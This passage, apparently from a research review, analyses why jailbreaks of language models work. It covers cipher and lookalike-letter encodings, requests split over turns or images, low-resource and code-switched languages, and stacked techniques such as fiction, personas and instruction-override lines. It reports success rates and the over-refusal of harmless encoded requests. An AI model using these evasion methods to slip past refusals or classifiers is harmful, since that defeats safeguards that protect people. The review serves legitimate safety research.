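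These rates count replies as refusals even if they only repeat the coded text or are irrelevant. Two independent annotators put roughly half to two-thirds of these refusals in those categories. But leaving out the repeated text made little difference to the results for lookalike letters.

Zhang and colleagues then followed Tülu through the three stages of its later training, which its developers have published. In plain text, the difference between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from 55 to 80 percentage points. With lookalike letters, it grew from 20 to 46 points, mainly because the model refused fewer harmless requests. Training therefore improved the model about as much on encoded text as on plain text, but encoded text stayed about 35 points behind. Unless the training data included such text, this counts against a strict version of the coverage explanation, in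 which training in plain English has no effect on how the model handles other forms of text.

### The same meaning in a different structure

Ciphers are one case of a broader problem that Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, set out to define. A model has structural safety generalisation if inputs with the same meaning receive equally safe responses, however the user presents them. To make this precise, take a rule *M* that pairs each input *x* with another that has the same meaning and is equally harmful, such as its translation into Welsh. If *R* is the model's response, the model is safe with respect to *M* when, for every pair,

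$$R(x)\ \text{is safe}\;\Rightarrow\; R(M(x))\ \text{is safe}$$

If the quiz assistant refuses to give the answers when asked in plain English, it must also refuse when the request is written in a cipher, shown in a picture or spread over several messages. The definition excludes most role-play, because asking the assistant to play a character changes the request itself.

The definition requires only consistency, so a model can satisfy it by refusing everything or by answering every harmful request. A useful test therefore needs harmless inputs as well. When Broomfield and colleagues included some, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 69% of the harmless requests presented in images.

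Their text experiments used a cipher that swaps words according to a key, so that "build an interesting birdhouse" could stand for "write an academic paper". They sent each prompt to eight models, either whole or divided over several turns of a conversation. The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, all date from 2024 or earlier. On average, 21.0% of the whole prompts and 24.1% of the divided prompts succeeded.

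The averages are similar, but the individual results differ widely. Of the attacks that succeeded on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only when divided and 8.3% only when whole. On GPT-4, dividing the prompt reduced success from 58% to 4% when it asked for a reply in Welsh, but raised success from 42% to 48% when it asked for one in cipher. If the effects of unfamiliar elements simply added up, dividing the prompt should have raised success in both cases.

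Images made a larger difference. Across six models, requests written in a single image succeeded 16.4% of the time, compared with 28.4% for requests spread over several images. GPT-4o's rates were 10% for typed text, 13% for one plain image and 37% for several. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, one plain image succeeded more often than several, at 72% compared with 30%, while typed text succeeded 3% of the time.

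The language results were just as uneven. Typed requests succeeded against GPT-4o 24% of the time in Welsh, 8% in Tamil and 10% in English, but none in Welsh or Tamil succeeded against the two Gemini models. When the researchers put the requests into images, those in Welsh and Tamil succeeded 8.6% of the time overall and those in English 22.4%. But the models properly understood only 2.8% of the Welsh and Tamil images, so the lower rate mainly reflects how poorly they could read them. The success rate was higher than the rate of understanding, which suggests that the scoring was generous. Broomfield and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any attempt scored above zero for harmful engagement.

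The comparisons still show that models can respond very differently to inputs with the same meaning. They don't show that rarity causes the difference, because the researchers couldn't measure how often each structure occurred in the models' safety training. The direction of the effect varied so much between models that differences in training seem a more likely explanation than any general property of images or ciphers. Broomfield and colleagues also built a guardrail that rewrites each input in plain English, which makes sense only if a model can understand the unfamiliar version.

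### If the model understands the request

Ciphers strengthen the objection that a model can't give an on-topic answer to a request it has misread. A fully coded request has no readable words that hint at the topic, so a model that answers it correctly must have decoded it. That favours the coverage version, unless the model understood the content but still missed the harm.

For example, the quiz assistant might work out that the user is asking in code what goes in the seventh box and retrieve the answer without activating whatever feature normally marks the user as a cheat.

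In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, two safety classifiers that label a prompt as safe or unsafe before a chatbot sees it. They trained a simple detector to recognise harmful requests from a classifier's activations on plain text, then applied the detector unchanged to encoded versions of other requests. If the detector finds harm in a prompt that the classifier labels safe, the classifier's activations contain information about the harm that its verdict doesn't reflect.

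This mismatch occurred for about 8 in 100 harmful prompts on Llama Guard 3 and 7 in 100 on WildGuard when invisible characters separated the letters. Both classifiers blocked most of the harmful prompts in this form. The mismatched cases are uncommon, but they support the coverage version because a signal of harm was present and did not affect the verdict.

The signal was also weaker than in plain text. When requests were written in lookalike letters, the detector's score for separating harmful from harmless requests on Llama Guard 3 fell from 0.94 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This partial loss is compatible with both versions.

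In Zhang and colleagues' first analysis, Llama Guard 3 seemed to recognise the harm in 77% of requests written in a Caesar cipher while blocking none of them. But the model it was built from couldn't decode that cipher, so the detector must have responded to something other than the requests' meaning. Harmful requests in the test set were longer on average than harmless ones, and a detector can use that difference without decoding the text. After adding controls, the researchers classed the true ciphers as unmeasured. Their findings therefore apply only to superficial changes in the characters, and only to classifiers. Researchers would need to take measurements on chatbots to learn whether their internal signals of harm and refusal separate in the same way during a jailbreak.

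A language model may also choose whether to refuse before it has decoded the whole request. It writes its answer a fragment at a time and may decode the message gradually as it does so. The choice usually comes in the first few words, when the model may have recovered the instruction to be helpful but not yet the harmful part. A fluent answer shows only that the model understood the request by the end. Rivasseau observed that models which first write the message out in plain English tend to keep refusing, as this explanation predicts. But safety training also covers plain English best, so the coverage version predicts the same thing.

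### Does decoding crowd out judgement?

Rivasseau proposes instead that the task's difficulty matters more than gaps in safety training. On this view, when communicating becomes hard enough, the model keeps trying to help but loses the caution it learned later in training, because decoding takes up capacity it would otherwise use to judge the request.

If the idea is right, success should be low for models that can't read a cipher, highest for those that can barely read it, and low again for those that read it easily. The coverage version, by contrast, gives no reason to expect refusal to return just because a model becomes fluent. Under that version, refusal would return when developers added suitable examples or when the model learned to refuse based on meaning.

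Comparing different ciphers can't easily show whether refusal weakens because decoding leaves the model too little capacity or because the cipher hides the words that prompt refusal, since a harder cipher usually does both. A more informative test would keep the cipher the same and ask the model for other judgements, such as whether a coded sum is wrong or a coded sentence contradicts itself. If decoding leaves too little capacity, the model should become worse at these judgements too. If only refusal suffers, lack of capacity is a poor explanation.

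Existing evidence counts against decoding effort as a general explanation. Tülu decoded the bold mathematical letters perfectly, yet it refused less than half as many harmful requests as in plain text. In *ASCII Attack*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that eleven open models gave harmful replies to 62% of requests framed as art criticism and 42% of matched direct requests. The framed requests needed no decoding, and the effect didn't shrink in larger models. The art criticism also gave the models an additional task, so this result may reflect competing objectives. It shows that refusal can weaken without decoding, but effort could still contribute when a cipher is hard.

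Supporters of the effort explanation could cite the lower quality of jailbroken answers as evidence. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) describes a consistent trade-off in earlier research, where jailbreaks that make a model more willing to comply also tend to make its answers worse. Replying in cipher can add further errors, such as misspelled words or missing detail.

*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measured this loss with questions that have known answers. In one experiment, the researchers instructed Llama 3.1 70B to refuse mathematics problems and then used jailbreaks to get answers. On the hardest problems, a method based on translation cut the model's accuracy by more than 40%, while a method that repeatedly rewrites the prompt in ordinary language cut it by more than 80%. If decoding were the main burden, the translated prompts should have reduced accuracy more than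 the rewritten ones. The loss also did not clearly grow with the difficulty of the mathematics, though it should if decoding and problem-solving compete for limited capacity. Rewriting may have lowered accuracy by changing or obscuring some of the questions.

More recent evidence suggests that the trade-off may not last. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that frontier models stay capable under a set of jailbreaks that includes several ciphers. If a model can answer difficult questions in cipher about as well as in plain English, decoding probably leaves it enough capacity to recognise a harmful question.

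## What do rare and mixed languages show?

Reports of "multilingual" jailbreaks often group prompts in rare languages with prompts that mix languages, although the two test different things. A prompt written entirely in Zulu uses a language that is scarce in training data, but it doesn't combine anything unusual. If switching between English and Spanish within a prompt weakens refusal, the combination is the likely cause, because a large model handles both languages well.

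Linguists call mixing languages code-switching, as in "I left my paraguas at the office, so I'll wait hasta que pare la lluvia". Suppose the quiz assistant refuses to give the answers when asked in English or in Spanish, but gives them when asked in a mixture of the two. That would be some of the cleanest evidence natural language could provide that jailbreaks work through unusual combinations.

### Languages with little training data

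Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used Google Translate to put 520 harmful requests into twelve languages. They sent them to GPT-4, translated the replies back into English and labelled them by hand. These are the results for English and the four languages with the least data. The last column, calculated from the others, leaves out the unclear replies:

| Language | Harmful | Refused | Unclear | Harmful, as a share of clear replies |
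|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Zulu | 53% | 17% | 30% | 76% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43% | 45% | 12% | 49% |
| Hmong | 29% | 5% | 67% | 86% |
| Guarani | 16% | 18% | 66% | 47% |

Hmong looks safer than Zulu only because GPT-4 so often failed to understand it. The paper's best-known figure, 79%, is the share of requests that worked in at least one of the four languages. If the attempts were independent and succeeded at the rates in the table, at least one would work 84% of the time, so the 79% doesn't suggest that the languages reinforce one another.

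None of the eight better-covered languages exceeded 15%. Yong and colleagues attributed the difference to mismatched generalisation, meaning that GPT-4 had learned enough Zulu to answer but its safety training hadn't extended to the language.

Machine translation could have made the requests vaguer and so less likely to prompt a refusal. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* by having native speakers translate 315 requests into nine languages. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 1% of them in English, 3.6% on average in three languages with plenty of data and 10.2% in the three with the least. Both teams tested the same version of GPT-4 and got similar results for Chinese (2.7% and 3.5%) and Bengali (13.3% and 12.7%). The comparison is rough because they used different requests, but it suggests that translation errors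 weren't the main cause of the unsafe answers.

Translation alone now works less well as a jailbreak against some leading models. According to *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025), GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 gave unsafe answers to at most 8% of plain harmful requests in any of ten languages.

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on African languages that each have more than 10 million speakers, and counted off-target replies separately from refusals. Across 16 models and six languages, the average refusal rate fell from 78% in English to 63% in the African languages, but harmful answers rose only from 16% to 17%. Off-target replies accounted for most of the drop in refusals, rising from 6% to 20%. Models also gave off-target replies to harmless requests more often in these languages, so the usual cause is probably poor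 comprehension rather than evasion.

Models vary widely around these averages, and some are fairly well protected even in a rare language. On 100 directly translated requests, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers to 2% in English and 58% in Yoruba. The rate rose from 2% to 7% for the larger Claude Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 8% for GPT-5.2.

### The weakest language in the mixture

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of requests in English and 20% in Zulu. If a mixture of the two succeeds 15% of the time, the Zulu alone could explain it. Evidence for an effect of combination requires a positive value of

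$$\Delta=\text{ASR}(A\text{ mixed with }B)-\max\{\text{ASR}(A),\,\text{ASR}(B)\}$$

where ASR is the attack success rate. This is a demanding test. A prompt that is half English contains only half as much Zulu, so a modest effect of mixing could still leave the total below the rate for Zulu alone.

A positive value can also mislead, because the English words help the model understand the request. Suppose the model understands 40% of the Zulu requests and answers half of those, for a success rate of 20%. If it understands 90% of the mixed requests and answers 30% of those, the rate is 27%. The mixed requests succeed more often even though the model answers a smaller share of the ones it understands. A convincing study therefore needs a baseline for every language in the mixture and a count of off-target replies.

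### Mixtures of many languages

In *Multilingual Blending*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2024) translated each word of 120 harmful questions into a language picked at random from a small set, and told the model to answer in the same mixed style. English with Chinese is the only two-language mixture for which they also report results for each language alone. GPT-3.5 gave unsafe answers to 1.7% of the questions in English, 2.5% in Chinese and 30% in the mixture. For GPT-4o the rates were 0%, 3.3% and 4.2%, so the mixture produced one more unsafe answer than Chinese did.

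The jump for GPT-3.5 may come more from the answer format than from the mixed-language question. When Song and colleagues asked questions in English but required answers in a mixture of four languages, GPT-3.5 gave unsafe answers to 21–25% of the questions, while GPT-4o gave no unsafe answers.

Mixtures of four languages provide better evidence for the claim. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 10–16% of the mixed questions even when it answered in English, compared with at most 6% of the questions in any of the twelve languages that Song and colleagues tested alone. But Danish was the only one of those twelve languages that also appeared in these mixtures.

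The choice of languages also mattered. With mixed answers, GPT-4o's rate was 8–18% for mixtures within one language family and 27–31% for mixtures across families, although all the languages were fairly well covered. The claim predicts this pattern if unrelated languages appear together less often in training data. Garbled text could also explain it, since word-by-word translation ignores grammar and the result is probably more garbled when the languages are less alike. Few bilingual people would write such sentences. The scoring was also crude because it relied on a toxicity-rating tool, though Song and colleagues read the replies and found most of them relevant.

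Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024), in *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, had GPT-4o rewrite Deng and colleagues' 315 requests as mixtures of up to ten languages, with about eight in a typical prompt. They compared these with the same requests in English, Chinese, Korean and Javanese:

| Model | Highest single-language rate | Mixture | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.0% | 29.5% | +10.5 |
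| GPT-4o | 21.0% | 26.0% | +5.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 28.6% | 33.6% | +5.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 41.1% | 46.7% | +5.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.2% | 43.2% | +6.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 13.4% | 3.2% | −10.2 |

All six models also refused requests in mixed languages less often than requests in any of the four single languages. Combining languages could explain this, but the mixtures also included Bengali, Swahili and others that were not among those four. The models may well refuse least often in one of these other languages. When Deng and colleagues put the same requests to an earlier version of ChatGPT, it gave unsafe answers to 28% of them in Bengali, against an average of 8% in Swahili and Javanese.

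Yoo and colleagues found that success rose with the number of languages in the mixture. This would happen even if mixing had no effect of its own, because larger mixtures are more likely to include the weakest language. A random pair from the ten languages has a one in five chance of including it, and a mixture of all ten always does.

The choice of translator affected the results about as much as mixing languages did. When the translations came from a language model instead of native speakers, Mistral's rate for mixtures fell from 43% to 35%, below its rate for Javanese. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the machine translations were more formal and direct, which made the harm easier to detect.

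The researchers did check whether replies were relevant. By that measure, GPT-4o understood 67% of the mixtures, compared with 59% of the Javanese requests and 89% of the English ones. One of the researchers also labelled the replies to 120 queries by hand, and these labels closely matched the automated ones.

Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, report much larger effects. They mixed English with each of ten languages and tested three small open models. Average rates of harmful answers rose from 9% to 68% for Phi, from 28% to 49% for Llama 3.1 and from 18% to 72% for Mistral. But they compared the mixed prompts only with English ones, so the other language alone could account for the whole increase.

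Their experiments on individual words are more informative. When they translated only the two most toxic words in English questions into Bengali, Mistral gave harmful answers to 18% of them, compared with 64% for full mixtures. Translating milder words instead produced an average rate of about 65% across the ten languages. So hiding the most toxic words did little here, whereas in the experiments with verse, removing harmful vocabulary seemed to matter a great deal.

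Banerjee and colleagues also estimated how much each word influenced the output, and found that harmful words had less influence in mixed prompts than in English ones. They concluded that the model had stopped recognising the harm, as the representation version predicts. However, the drop appeared in cases where the model answered the English prompt safely and the mixed one harmfully, so the words' influence may have differed because the outputs did.

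### English with one African language

Akinode and colleagues came closest to the test that the claim needs. They had 343 requests in English, in six African languages, and in a mixture of each of those languages with English. A bilingual speaker corrected the mixed versions until they sounded natural. Seven models have figures for all three conditions, averaged here over the six languages:

| Model | Harmful: English | Harmful: African language | Harmful: mixture | Refused: English | Refused: African language | Refused: mixture |
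|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 25.9% | 24.2% | 67.9% | 52.5% | 62.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.3% | 12.9% | 10.4% | 83.1% | 74.9% | 82.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 23.6% | 17.2% | 16.5% | 73.2% | 69.6% | 75.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.7% | 28.9% | 21.6% | 71.1% | 42.0% | 64.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.8% | 12.0% | 11.4% | 70.0% | 71.3% | 74.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 23.3% | 22.2% | 18.8% | 72.3% | 52.3% | 65.8% |
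| DeepSeek 3.2 | 22.2% | 18.5% | 19.2% | 71.1% | 55.2% | 63.7% |

On these averages, mixing languages didn't raise any model's rate of harmful answers above the higher of the two single-language rates, or bring its refusal rate below the lower of the two. Across the 42 pairings of seven models and six languages, the mixture drew more harmful answers than both of its languages in only two, by less than two points each time. With 343 requests, differences that small could easily be chance. The English words mostly helped the models understand the requests, which they then mostly refused.

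The figures for seven other models cover the African languages and the mixtures, but not the same requests in English. For six of these models, mixing languages changed the average rate of harmful answers by less than four percentage points. For the seventh, Gemini 3.1, it rose from 3% to 27%.

Better comprehension explains part of Gemini's increase, because its off-target replies fell from 60% to 9%. But among the remaining replies, harmful answers still rose from about 7% to 29%. On a wider set of requests in English alone, Gemini gave harmful answers to only 2%, so the rise could be a real effect of combination. However, Gemini's replies were off target 22% of the time even in English, and no other model exceeded 9%, so the way the test handled its replies may have distorted the figures.

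A safety filter offers a simpler test because it only labels prompts and so has no competing objectives. *Going PLACES* (2026) tested ShieldGemma, a filter for harmful prompts, on mixed-language requests for pictures. For 2.13% of the prompts, the filter flagged an English translation but passed the mixed original. It passed more than 90% of the prompts in each form, so at least a fifth of those it flagged in English passed in their mixed form. However, any rewording will move some borderline prompts across a filter's threshold, and English was again the only baseline.

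### Judges and tokenisers

Scoring errors could create an apparent effect of mixing languages or hide a real one. Akinode and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label the replies, then asked three native speakers per language to label a sample. GPT-4.1 agreed with the majority of speakers on 80% of the Swahili replies but only 57% of the Amharic ones. The native speakers judged 26% of GPT-5.2's sampled replies harmful, while GPT-4.1 labelled 9% harmful across the full set of African-language prompts. The sample may have contained harder requests, but the automated rates could well be too low.

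Errors by automated judges can distort comparisons with the weakest-language baseline. Yoo and colleagues noticed that models tend to answer mixed prompts in English, the language these judges assess most accurately. If a judge misses harmful answers in Yoruba but catches them in English, mixing will seem more dangerous than it is compared with using Yoruba alone.

Judges also differ in strictness. Yoo and colleagues recorded a 15% success rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo in plain English, while Deng and colleagues recorded under 1% for an earlier version on the same 315 requests. The difference in versions may explain some of the gap, but the two studies' rates can't be safely compared.

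*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) compares the probabilities that a model assigns to fixed answers. It does not score free-form replies because safety failures are hard to distinguish from broken grammar in poorly covered languages.

Tokenisation, which divides text into word fragments called tokens, is another complication because it splits some scripts into many more pieces than others. In Akinode and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 gave off-target replies to 31% of the 343 requests in Amharic but 8% in Hausa, although the two languages have similar amounts of data. The researchers suspect the cause is Amharic's script, Ge'ez, which tokenisers handle inefficiently. A prompt that alternates between scripts might likewise produce unusual tokens, and these could cause any loss of refusal, rather than the mixture of languages. English mixed with Spanish, which uses the same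 script, would therefore be a better test than English mixed with Chinese.

### Ordinary speech and unusual text

Code-switching is routine for bilingual people, so a mixed prompt may seem ordinary to its writer even if it is unfamiliar to the model. It is unclear how unfamiliar such prompts are to models. Yoo and colleagues point out that research collections of code-switched text cover only a few language pairs, all of which include English, such as Hindi and English. Pretraining data is much broader and probably includes many mixed posts from social media. But *Code Mixologist* (2026), a guide to building models for mixed-language text, reports that current models still often fail on such input, for instance by unexpectedly switching back to English.

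If jailbreaks work by combining concepts that rarely occur together in a model's training data, the rarest language pairs should weaken refusal most, even when the model handles each language equally well. For example, a model should refuse harmful prompts that mix Hindi and English more often than ones that mix Hindi and Danish. To test this, researchers would have to count how often each pair occurs together in the training data and compare pairs whose languages produce similar refusal rates when used alone.

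### A shared signal for refusal

Evidence from inside models suggests that refusal relies on a mechanism shared across languages, rather than on separate safeguards for each language that a mixed prompt might evade. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) examined a direction in a model's activations that refusal depends on. The researchers extracted this direction from prompts in German, Chinese or Thai, then removed it while the model answered requests in other languages. In all three models they tested, compliance rose to around 90% or more in every language where safety training had worked, regardless of which language the direction came from. Gemma 2 9B already complied with about 58% of requests in Yoruba, and removing the direction raised this to over 90%.

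*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) repeated the experiment with languages with less data. Removing a direction extracted from Belarusian raised compliance to 90–97% in every language tested, including English. Removing directions extracted from Bashkir and Tajik had no measurable effect in any language, including those two. The model already rarely refused in Bashkir or Tajik, and the researchers allowed for this in their comparison.

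Refusal therefore seems to depend on one signal that many languages share but that is weak or inconsistent in the least-covered ones. This helps explain why safety training mostly in English can protect other languages, and why it doesn't protect all of them. The finding doesn't show whether the model fails to recognise harm in Bashkir or recognises it without connecting it to refusal.

A model presumably relies on the same signal whether a request is in German, Chinese or a mix of the two. Mixing them should then make little difference unless the mixture weakens the signal. Researchers could test this by translating a request from German into Chinese one word at a time and measuring the signal after each change. If the signal was strong in the fully German and fully Chinese versions but weaker in between, the mixture would be responsible.

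## Do combined techniques succeed more often than their parts predict?

Many jailbreaks combine several techniques in one prompt, such as a code, a role and a set of rules for the reply. As with mixed languages, the combination can be compared with its strongest part. It can succeed more often than that part even if the techniques don't reinforce one another, because someone who tries three techniques separately also gets three chances to succeed.

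### What the parts predict

Suppose technique *i* succeeds on a share $p_i$ of requests, and the techniques succeed or fail independently of one another. The share of requests on which at least one of *k* techniques works is then

$$P_{\text{separate}}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{k}(1-p_i)$$

If three techniques each succeed 30% of the time, independently of one another, a user who tries each in a separate prompt to the quiz assistant has a 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, chance of getting the answers. A single prompt that used all three and succeeded 50% of the time would beat each technique by 20 points, but it would still succeed less often than the three separate prompts.

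This formula usually overestimates how often separate attempts succeed, because some requests are easier than others. Suppose half the requests are mild, and two techniques each succeed independently on 60% of the mild requests and on none of the severe ones. Each technique then succeeds on 30% of all requests, so the formula predicts that at least one will succeed on 51%. But at least one succeeds on 84% of the mild requests and neither succeeds on the severe ones, so the actual rate is 42%. A prompt combining both techniques that succeeded on 46% of requests would do better than the separate attempts but fall short of the formula's prediction.

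Data from Wei and colleagues show how large this effect can be. On their larger set of 317 requests, the three strongest jailbreaks succeeded against GPT-4 93%, 86% and 86% of the time. If their failures had been independent, fewer than one request should have resisted all three, but about 13 did. Two of the three share most of their ingredients, so the overlap in their failures isn't surprising. Counting the requests on which at least one part works would be better than assuming independence, and researchers can do this whenever they test the parts on the same requests.

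A combination of techniques supports the claim that jailbreaks work through unusual combinations only if it succeeds more often than separate attempts. Even then the support is limited, because the effects of ordinary pressures on a model can also add up, even when the pairing is common.

### The 2023 results

Wei and colleagues measured three techniques both separately and together on their main set of 32 requests. The models are long out of date, but few later studies report all the figures this comparison needs:

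| Technique | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Request and reply in code | 34% | 38% |
| Rules that exclude the usual wording of a refusal | 25% | 16% |
| A prescribed opening for the reply | 22% | 0% |
| *Predicted if the three were independent* | *61%* | *48%* |
| All three in one prompt | 56% | 66% |

With 32 requests, each observed rate for the combination has a standard error of about nine percentage points. GPT-4's result is therefore consistent with what separate attempts would achieve. Claude's is 18 points higher than predicted, but the prediction is uncertain too, so the gap is only about one and a half standard errors.

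Adding a fourth technique, which restricts the style of the reply, makes the difference between the models clearer. Wei and colleagues tested two versions of it separately. If the four techniques worked independently, we would expect the combination to succeed 70% or 75% of the time on GPT-4 and 61% or 53% on Claude, depending on which version's success rate we use. It actually succeeded 69% of the time on GPT-4 and 84% on Claude. So the techniques probably reinforced one another on Claude, including one that never worked alone, but there is no sign of this on GPT-4.

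By a different baseline, the three techniques made each other less effective on GPT-4. This baseline assumes that each technique multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by a fixed amount, as it might if the techniques influenced a single decision separately. GPT-4 answered one of the 32 plain requests, so the starting odds were 1 to 31. The techniques multiplied those odds by about 16, 10 and 9, so together they should have produced odds of about 47 to 1, or a success rate of 98%. The observed rate was only 56%. The calculation depends heavily on that one answered request, but it shows that calling a combination "more than the sum of its parts" requires specifying how the parts should add up.

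The clearest reinforcement in the 2023 data is between the two parts of the coding technique, coding the request and coding the reply. Coding only the request worked 9% of the time on GPT-4 and never on Claude, as the cipher results showed. Coding only the reply worked 6% of the time on GPT-4 and 3% on Claude. If the two parts worked independently, using both would succeed 14% of the time on GPT-4 and 3% on Claude, far below the 34% and 38% in the table. Sampling error can't plausibly explain Claude's result.

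However, a coded question with an answer in the same code is hardly an odd pairing, and is arguably more natural than a coded question with a plain answer. Wei and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't involve rarity, in which the part of a reply the model has already written influences whether it goes on to refuse. If that part is in code, it may provide less of a cue to stop.

Adding techniques didn't always help. Against Claude, a longer combination succeeded on one fewer request than the four-part version. The combinations didn't work on GPT-3.5 Turbo, apparently because it couldn't follow such complex prompts.

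### Every pair of twelve techniques

*Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs much more systematically. It used twelve simple techniques, including translation, paraphrase, fiction and role-play. For each pair, a language model rewrote 520 harmful requests using one technique, then rewrote the results using the other. Order can matter, so twelve techniques make 132 ordered pairs.

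Bugnot and colleagues tested the pairs on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and a DeepSeek chat model. These models were already old when the study appeared in May 2026. The researchers chose them partly because stricter models might have blocked all the weaker techniques and left nothing to compare.

A pair counted as a success if both techniques were still recognisable in the final prompt and it had a higher attack success rate than either technique alone. Only 5% to 14% of the 132 pairs met both conditions, depending on the model. No pair outperformed both of its techniques in all three models.

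Many pairs failed because one technique interfered with the other. For example, when the first technique disguised individual letters or encrypted the request, the second often left no recognisable trace. Bugnot and colleagues excluded pairs that too rarely showed traces of both techniques, which removed about half of the pairs. The share that succeeded more often than either technique alone was therefore about twice as high among the remaining pairs as among all pairs, at 10% to 28%.

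Even those figures probably overstate how often techniques reinforce one another. Two techniques that each succeed 7% of the time, the average on GPT-4 Turbo, would succeed on 14% of requests if tried separately. A prompt combining them that succeeded on 9% would pass the researchers' test but do worse than trying both separately. Some pairs must also have passed by luck, since any improvement counted. On the DeepSeek model, the typical pair had only 134 prompts that still contained both techniques, which gives a standard error of 2.6 percentage points at a success rate of 10%. The comparison also used different requests, because the researchers scored each technique on all 520 but each pair only on those whose prompts still contained both techniques.

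A combination of techniques can look effective because one of them is strong on its own. Fiction alone succeeded 63% of the time on the DeepSeek model, 70% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 47% on GPT-4 Turbo, while most of the other techniques scored below 20%. Adding fiction to a weaker technique usually raised that technique's success rate, but not above the rate for fiction alone. If the pair were compared only with the weaker technique, combining them would appear to produce a large gain.

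These results count against the simplest version of the claim, that strangeness itself stops models from refusing. One group of pairs combined an instruction to disregard earlier instructions with translation, paraphrase, encryption or disguised letters. Both techniques were still present in an average of 338 of the 520 prompts, but the pairs succeeded less than 1% of the time. Bugnot and colleagues didn't report how many of these prompts the models understood, so some may have failed because the models couldn't understand them.

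No pair worked on every model, and this result is harder to interpret. As with verse, a cause in pretraining data should affect several models alike, so differences in safety training may explain why the successful pairs varied. But gains due to luck would also vary from model to model.

### From one category in seven to five

In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (April 2026), Shida, Imai and Kansa report a much larger gain from combining techniques. They tested gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with a special format, an expert role and a request that the model assess its own answer. The success rate rose from 14.3% with the format alone to 71.4% with all three. They concluded that safety training had taught the model to resist each technique but not the combination.

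They used 70 prompts, ten in each of seven categories of harm. Yet every rate they report for these combinations is a whole number of sevenths, and they list it beside the number of categories in which the attack succeeded:

| Elements in the prompt | Successful categories | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 1 of 7 | 14.3% |
| Format and role | 2 of 7 | 28.6% |
| Role and self-assessment | 3 of 7 | 42.9% |
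| Format and self-assessment | 5 of 7 | 71.4% |
| All three | 5 of 7 | 71.4% |

If the rates count categories rather than replies, they aren't attack success rates in the usual sense, and the effective sample size is seven. An increase from 10 successes in 70 to 50 in 70 would be very strong evidence that the prompts differ in effectiveness. An increase from one in seven to five in seven is much weaker evidence, because equally effective prompts would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in ten.

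Shida and colleagues also never tested the role or the self-assessment request alone, so we can't calculate how often separate attempts would have succeeded. If adding the role never makes self-assessment less effective, self-assessment alone would succeed in at most three of the seven categories. Combining it with the format would then succeed at most 51% of the time if the two worked independently. The observed rate of 71.4% is higher, but by less than one and a half categories.

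The third element, the role, added nothing, since the format and self-assessment did as well without it. Shida and colleagues attribute their results to overload, meaning that extra tasks use up capacity the model needs for judging safety. This resembles Rivasseau's explanation for ciphers but differs from the claim about unusual combinations. Several ordinary tasks might overload a model, while it might easily handle two simple ones it has never seen together. The experiment varied the number of tasks and their unfamiliarity at the same time, so it can't separate their effects.

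### Sampling from a hundred million combinations

The largest recent test of combinations is *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI. The team collected 67 building blocks from published research, public code and online forums, and added a few of their own. Companies often block the exact wording of well-known jailbreaks, so the researchers usually wrote new versions based on the same idea.

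The catalogue has 23 ways of carrying the request, such as a story or an unfinished document. It also has 21 additions, such as a persona or a false claim of authority, 17 ways of transforming text, and 6 follow-up messages. Each complete jailbreak uses one carrier, any number of compatible additions, and at most one transformation and one follow-up. These limits still allow more than 100 million variants.

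Timm and colleagues allowed only one transformation because models often can't read a prompt after several. Their test therefore left out some of the strangest combinations, which they believed usually fail.

From this catalogue they drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester designed another 500. They tried each one on requests in five areas of serious misuse, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. A combination that succeeded on at least half of eight requests in an area moved on to 24 new ones, and if it passed again, to the full set of 72. Timm and colleagues called it universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in at least one area. They found the following numbers of universal jailbreaks in July 2026:

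| Model | From 1,000 random combinations | From 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The true numbers may be somewhat higher. When the researchers checked their automated scoring against human labels on 600 replies, it had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the safe replies.

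Timm and colleagues estimated that a budget-conscious attacker with the same tools could find one universal jailbreak by random search for $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two searches also found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

None of these 1,500 combinations worked on all four systems, as some should have if unfamiliar combinations defeated language models in general. The large difference between companies suggests that the outcome depends mostly on how each developer has protected its model.

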